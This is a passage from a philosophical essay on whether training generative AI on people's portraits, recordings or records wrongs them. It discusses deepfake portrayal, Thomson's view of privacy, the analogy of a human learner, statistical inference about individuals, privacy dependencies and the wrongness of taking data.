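The neighbour won because part of the cave was his. A café owner who gets rich from the crowds leaving the theatre next door owes the theatre nothing. Profit makes it worse to use someone else's property, and it may determine how much compensation is fair, but it doesn't show that they owned it. An argument from unfair gain therefore depends on one of the other arguments, such as those based on Anna's authority over her image or the norms under which she shared it.

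Another fairness complaint doesn't depend on ownership. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out that the people who bear the privacy risks of training data often differ systematically from those who benefit, as when patients' records improve healthcare for others. A generator that leaks the likenesses of 3,000 people in its training data concentrates the risk even more. This unequal sharing of risks and benefits is a good reason to protect or pay those people, but it doesn't show that the company wronged someone who bore almost no risk.

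### Being portrayed against one's will

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) argues that we should have a say in how realistic digital media portray us, because our faces and voices are central to how other people know us. For de Ruiter, whether a deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what the maker intended. The most distinctive wrong is using data about someone's face or voice to portray her in a way she would not be willing to be portrayed.

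De Ruiter explicitly excludes "avatar deepfakes", which use invented faces, citing the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* as an example. To hide the identities of LGBT people who had fled persecution, the film gave them other faces. De Ruiter says these faces belonged to nobody, but the filmmakers used the faces of volunteers. The mistake shows how hard it is to tell from a finished picture whether a face is invented.

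De Ruiter's argument covers some partial likenesses but not others. It fits Christine Li's complaint well, even if the resemblance was imperfect. Fans told her that a villain in an AI drama had her face, so viewers were in effect watching a portrayal of her that she would have refused. Qihai's case is less clear, because the blended faces look like her only at first glance. The argument does not apply to a training subject whom nobody could identify, since no one has portrayed her. Kirkpatrick adds that accounts like de Ruiter's explain what is wrong with spreading a deepfake but not with making one. If so, they would give no reason to object to the faces in DCFace that match real people but that hardly anyone has seen.

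In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen discuss a closer parallel, "frankenporn", which digitally fuses parts of different women into a character who cannot consent to anything. No single woman appears in it, but they see it as a form of objectification. This suggests that a picture could wrong people even if it portrays none of them. But part of what is disturbing is that someone selected the women and combined their bodies for a sexual purpose. A developer who trains a general model on millions of portraits need not have that purpose, so the objection applies more easily to someone who uses the model to make pornography.

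### Who owns facts about faces?

In a 1975 article, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that privacy is a separate right. She imagined people using an X-ray device to look at a picture that a man keeps in his safe. She argued that this violates his right over the picture, and that we don't need a further right to privacy to explain why it is wrong. On her view, the right to privacy is a cluster of other rights, many of them over our property and our bodies.

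If Thomson is right, Anna can't rely on privacy alone. She must name some other right that the company violated, and someone who publishes her own portrait has let people look at it. But this is mainly a dispute about how to classify rights. Thomson accepted that people have rights not to be looked at or listened to in some circumstances, and her view is compatible with people also having a right over how others use their image.

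Thomson's second claim helps developers more. Munch (2021) quotes her in *Don't Look* as saying that "none of us has a right over any fact" that would forbid others from knowing it. A generator trained on 70,000 portraits learns mostly general facts about faces. These are not facts about Anna, and it would be odd if she could veto their use because her portrait was among the examples.

This is a strong defence of a finished model that has kept nothing identifiable, but a weak one of how the developer got the portraits. Nineteenth-century anatomists learned general facts about the human body from stolen corpses. Nobody owned those facts, but the thefts were still wrong. For Thomson too, the wrong lies in how someone finds out a fact, for example by spying, not in knowing it. The defence also fails for distinctive features, such as a mole and a scar in the same places as Anna's, because they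 are not general facts about faces.

### A kid with a guitar

Suno compares its model to a kid who learns to make rock music by listening to rock music. People often learn from others' work without permission, and nobody thinks that a young guitarist wrongs the bands on the radio by learning from their songs. A developer can ask why it should be wrong for a computer to learn from recordings too.

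The musicians' lawyers answer that no one could hear even a fraction of a percent of online music in a lifetime, whereas Suno copied practically all of it. They add that a kid learns slowly, imperfectly and without a direct commercial purpose.

The point about commerce is weak. Many musicians learn to earn a living, and the complaint itself says that Isbell grew up around famous recording studios in Alabama and got a songwriting and publishing deal at 21. Its account of his youth suggests a better distinction, which is that the session players who shaped his music chose to mentor him. But he presumably also learned from the records of musicians he never met.

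Scale matters more, because a model's effects are larger than a person's and people may not have expected them when they shared their work. A guitarist can play only one concert at a time, whereas a model can serve millions of customers at once and compete with everyone it learned from, which is a reason to worry about harm. Musicians who released records before such models existed expected human listeners and imitators, so training a model on the records may break the norms under which they shared them, a concern that depends on contextual integrity. The number of listeners alone doesn't create a wrong, since if one person's listening wrongs nobody, a million people's listening doesn't either. The comparison with a human learner is therefore a fair reply to the claim that any learning without permission is wrong, but not to the claim that people shared their work on narrower terms.

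Comparing a model to a student also assumes that the model only learns. A guitarist who memorizes a song and sells recordings of it owes royalties, and a generator that copies its training data is likewise doing more than learning.

### Is it wrong to infer something about a person?

Using a model to find out something about Anna is a separate act from training it on her portrait. The user might wrong her even if the model only imputes a trait and leaks nothing from her own record.

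Munch argues that people can be wronged even when no one can recognize them. Some people think that X-raying a safe violates the owner's privacy but predicting its contents from statistics does not, because a prediction yields only a probability. Munch replies that some of our reasons for objecting to privacy violations also apply to predictions. One reason is that people may abuse what they find out. An employer who is 85% sure that an applicant is seriously ill may reject her just as readily as one who has read her medical file. Munch concludes that some statistical inferences are as objectionable as spying, but does not say which.

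The argument is convincing if the prediction is about as reliable as spying would be, and many predictions are not. Munch mentions research in which software inferred sexual orientation from faces with up to 91% accuracy. That figure comes from an easy test, in which the software saw photographs of a gay man and a straight man and had to tell which was which. If 5% of men are gay, software that good could flag about 83% of gay men while also flagging 17% of straight men. Out of 1,000 men, that is about 42 gay men and 162 straight men, so four out of five flagged men would be straight.

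Engelmann and Nissenbaum warn against assuming that AI can infer "everything from everything". They use "conceptual overfitting" to mean forcing a complicated trait to fit whatever data are convenient, even if the data hardly bear on it. A bad prediction can still hurt the person it is about, but the harm comes from spreading a falsehood, not from exposing a secret.

Mainz (2024) defends the opposite view in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, arguing that inferences from legitimately obtained information violate nobody's right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows that people on dialysis have failing kidneys, so he infers that Smith's kidneys are failing, although Smith didn't realize he was revealing this. Mainz thinks this inference doesn't violate Smith's right to privacy, because Tom learned about the dialysis legitimately.

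This seems right about Tom but doubtful as a general rule. A detective who follows a woman through public streets for a year sees only what any passer-by could see at each moment. The complete record may still show where she worships, whom she loves and which clinic she attends, and many people would say that compiling it violates her privacy. Similarly, someone who shares one harmless fact has not agreed to what a company can work out by combining it with a million other people's records she has never seen.

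Mainz's principle also does not justify inferences from data that a company should not have had. Mainz concedes that companies and governments may have obtained much of their data illegitimately. So even on this permissive view, a company that infers Anna's ethnicity or health with a model trained on scraped portraits must justify how it got the portraits.

### People who were never in the data

A model can also reveal things about people who aren't in its training data. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) describes three ways in which one person's disclosures can expose another: through their social ties, their similarities and their differences. A friend who posts a group photograph exposes everyone in it. Patients who share their records make it easier to guess the diagnosis of someone with similar symptoms. And if most applicants show an insurer their X-rays, the insurer may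 suspect that those who refuse have something to hide.

Genetic databases are a well-known example. According to Jotwell, police now routinely search the profiles people upload to consumer genetics services to find those people's distant relatives who may have committed crimes. The relatives never agreed to these searches.

Faces work similarly within families. If Anna's identical twin consents to training, the generator may leak the twin's features, and friends may recognize them as Anna's. It would be strange to say the twin wronged Anna by sharing pictures of her own face. Giving Anna a veto would take away the twin's control over her own image. If anyone wrongs Anna, it is more plausibly someone who uses the generated face in a way that misrepresents her, or a company that ignores her after she points out the resemblance.

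*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) argues for collective data protection against predictions about third parties based on many other people's anonymous data. Individual consent can't solve this problem, because imputation works without Anna's record. Anonymizing the other records doesn't help her either, because the prediction doesn't need anyone's name except hers. Her complaint is about what someone does with the model, so rules on its use would protect her better than rules on collecting the data.

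### If the wrong is in the taking

If a company wrongs Anna by taking her portrait without permission, it wrongs her whether or not any generated face looks like her. The company whose generator leaks 3,000 of its 100,000 subjects would then have wronged all 100,000, and the leaks would wrong the 3,000 again. Deleting the generated faces that match real people would not resolve Anna's complaint. Differential privacy would not resolve it either, because it doesn't give her a choice about the use of her portrait.

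People in the data who gave permission would not have this complaint, even if some outputs resembled them. This would be true of the Icons8 models if their releases covered this use. Steven Grove, the gun shop owner, would not have this complaint either if his photographs were never used, although he suffered far more than most people in training data. Nor would Anna if only her twin was in the data.

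This can wrong Anna even if nobody at the company looks at her portrait. Munch, in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, makes a similar point about the US National Security Agency, which collected vast amounts of data but examined little of it. Most people's secrets stayed secret, but the agency could still have violated their right to privacy. Munch's explanation is that privacy rights protect people against certain forms of inquiry. *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* rejects that explanation and argues that the puzzle has a simpler solution that isn't specific to privacy.

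Munch's explanation may not apply to face generators in any case. An intelligence agency stores messages so it can investigate particular people later, whereas the developer of a face generator is interested in faces in general, not in Anna. The norms under which she shared her portrait are a better basis for her complaint.

How serious the wrong is depends on what the company took. Copying a portrait that Anna posted publicly is probably a minor wrong, and some people will reasonably doubt that it is wrong at all. Copying a patient's scans from a hospital without permission is worse. Training on images of child sexual abuse is a grave wrong to the survivors even if the model's output resembles none of them, because no one was ever entitled to share or use those images.

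It is harder to say what the company should do afterwards. In the Kentucky case, every tour crossed the neighbour's land again, so the wrong continued for as long as the business did. But a trained generator can run without Anna's portrait. If it has kept nothing identifiable about her, the company could answer her complaint by deleting its copy of the portrait, paying her and asking permission before it trains another model. The best argument for making the company delete the generator as well is deterrence, because a company that can always keep what it built has little reason to ask first.
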